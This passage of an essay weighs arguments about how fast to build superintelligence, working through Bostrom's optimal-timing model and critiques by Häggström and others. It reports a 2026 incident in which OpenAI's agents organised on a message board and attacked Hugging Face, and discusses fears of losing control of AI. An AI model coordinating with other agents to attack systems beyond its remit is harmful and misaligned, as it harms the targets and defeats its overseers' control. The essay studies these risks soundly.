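Amodei is more specific. According to Häggström's *Full speed ahead!*, he imagines a century of scientific progress in a decade once there is a "country of geniuses in a data center". But these benefits also begin only above a level of ability that AI hasn't reached, so slow progress before then is only weak evidence against them. Suppose an optimist instead expected benefits at every level, with a 20% chance that each milestone would bring a visible jump in growth or health. Five milestones without a jump would cut the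 odds of that view to about a third of what they were, just as five safe milestones did for the view that there is danger at every level. Anyone who still expects large benefits because AI isn't yet capable enough to bring them should accept the same reasoning from pessimists about harms.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts P(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who calculated in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. People could check his figure against the parish records, which they can't do for a probability of doom or flourishing. Narrower forecasts, such as the Forecasting Research Institute panel's figures for life expectancy, are easier to test. Common Dreams' *Big Tech GOP Donor Marc Andreessen Claims AI Better Than Human Workers* reports another from Andreessen, who predicted a "massive jobs boom".

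### How many lives does delay cost?

About 170,000 people die every day, and accelerationists hope that each milestone brings us closer to medicine that could prevent such deaths. Bostrom (2026) turns this hope into a mathematical argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to heart surgery that might kill a patient who will die of the disease without it.

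His model considers only people who are alive today. Without superintelligence, they have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, it keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching it immediately therefore raises life expectancy if:

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

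Those figures compare launching now with never launching. If safety research lowers the risk over time, it may be better to wait. Bostrom's formula for the best wait, in years, is:

wait = (1/r) × ln[p × (m + r) ÷ (m − n)]

Here *p* is the risk of extinction today, *m* is the yearly death rate now (1/40), *n* is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is how fast safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the formula gives 0.67 years, or about eight months.

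In the model, waiting a year to launch would lower the risk of extinction by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die each year, and an immediate launch would have had an 80% chance of saving them, so waiting would also lower the average person's chance of survival by about two points. The benefit of waiting is slightly larger than the harm at first, but it shrinks as the risk falls. After eight months the two are equal, and launching becomes the best choice in the model, with an 18.6% chance of killing everyone.

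The best wait depends heavily on other assumptions. In the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, it grows to 2.6 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before. It falls to zero if life after superintelligence is also twice as good. With a starting risk of 50% and without the 3% discount, the wait is 9.4 years. If safety research lowers a 20% risk by only 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk too little.

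The model also overstates the death rate. It gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. Most people alive today are young enough to wait a while. Using 0.75% in the formula lengthens the wait in the worked case from eight months to about eleven years. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people alive now will rise as they age. The case for hurrying is therefore much weaker than the eight-month figure suggests, even if we accept Bostrom's other assumptions.

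Bostrom advises developers to reach AGI quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects researchers to learn fastest once they can study a finished AGI. In one version of the model, developers also run safety tests, launching sooner if the system passes and waiting longer if it fails. On this view, a milestone in ability means the pause is closer, and developers should use evidence about how the system behaves to decide when to end it.

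He also doubts that AI just short of AGI would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world. So we can't multiply 170,000 daily deaths by 30 to find how many lives would be lost if one of today's models were delayed by a month. That many would be lost only if the delay also postponed superintelligence by a month and superintelligence would have saved nearly everyone immediately.

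### Who counts in the calculation?

Leaving out future people makes a large difference. Suppose 100 billion people would live in the future if humanity survived (an invented figure, and a low one by many philosophers' standards). A year's delay that lowers the risk of extinction by two percentage points would save two billion of them on average, while about 62 million people would die during the delay. An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who care about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

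One reader of Bostrom's paper argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything for slim chances of immortality, and humanity might well be extinct. Another defended the focus on people alive now. Birth rates are falling around the world, and when asked in the simplest way, most people in one survey didn't find human extinction uniquely bad. Many people do seem to care most about the living, but that doesn't mean they give future people no weight.

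Häggström objects that Bostrom also ignores what living people want. He thinks the average person would not accept anything like a 95% risk, or even a 1% risk, of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He argues that companies should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

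Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In reply to readers, he added that he wouldn't endorse a focus on people alive today as his overall view, but that it could be part of a more plausible one. Häggström calls this kind of disclaimer a "deniability clause" and fears that politicians will take the numbers literally. Still, Bostrom makes a good point that a pause could harm people, because even one that saves humanity could delay AI's benefits until it is too late for many who are old or ill today.

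### If AI can cure ageing, what else can it do?

An accelerationist who takes a milestone as proof that AI will transform medicine and the economy must also accept that AI will be powerful enough to do great harm. In May 2026 Andreessen described a future programmer "overseeing an org chart of bots" numbering in the thousands, and he expected such "armies" of AI workers to spread to medicine and law. Two months later, OpenAI's agents organised themselves on a message board and attacked Hugging Face. Anyone who expects armies of AI workers to be useful needs a reason to think they will stay under control.

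On its own, a milestone in AI ability should usually raise a forecaster's fears along with her hopes. Accelerationists could find reassurance in the fact that doctors could check each treatment an AI proposes, and that hospitals can use its advice without giving it control of anything, since capability doesn't by itself give an AI power. But these are claims about how people will supervise AI, and a milestone in ability doesn't support them.

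Sacks partly avoids this problem because he didn't expect superintelligence soon. In 2025 he called AGI overhyped and said that models still depended on people to set their goals and check their work. That view makes doom easier to dismiss, but it also weakens the argument that every month of delay will cause millions of deaths.

### What the incidents of 2026 changed

After the Hugging Face attack, Sacks still thought the fear of AI was excessive. He told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (September 2026) that it was "becoming a panic" and that the risks could be managed. He said of AI companies that worry about losing control, "If you can't control it, then don't do it." When Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace, he told them to go ahead and slow down. He opposed making new regulation a condition of slowing down, and argued that China would race ahead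 if American companies stopped.

The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes him saying that after the Hugging Face attack it was "simply good business" for the two companies to give up some power for reliability. He pointed out that they could face huge legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. So he seems to have treated the attack as evidence that the products were unreliable, not that AI might cause a catastrophe. The threat of legal claims may well discourage attacks like the one in July, but it can't deter a company from risking a disaster that would leave nobody to sue or cause more damage than the company could ever pay for.

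Sacks has also described a fear that sounds more like a safety researcher's. In August 2025 he thought the most likely dystopia was an alliance of corporate and state power. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article that praises him, quotes him saying that his "biggest worry" is a company training a superintelligence to see itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. He called this "a recipe for Frankenstein". The article doesn't say when he made the remark, and he blames Anthropic's training choices rather than the July attack. In May 2025 he had also called losing control of superintelligence a legitimate worry, though he thought there was no evidence for the level of alarm. His emphasis may have changed, but we would need his probabilities from before and after the incidents to know whether his estimate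 did.

Some people who build AI did become more worried. Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, reports that the leader of one AI lab said the Hugging Face incident had substantially increased his concern that the labs would lose control. Pariser doesn't name him, so we don't know whether he was ever an accelerationist.
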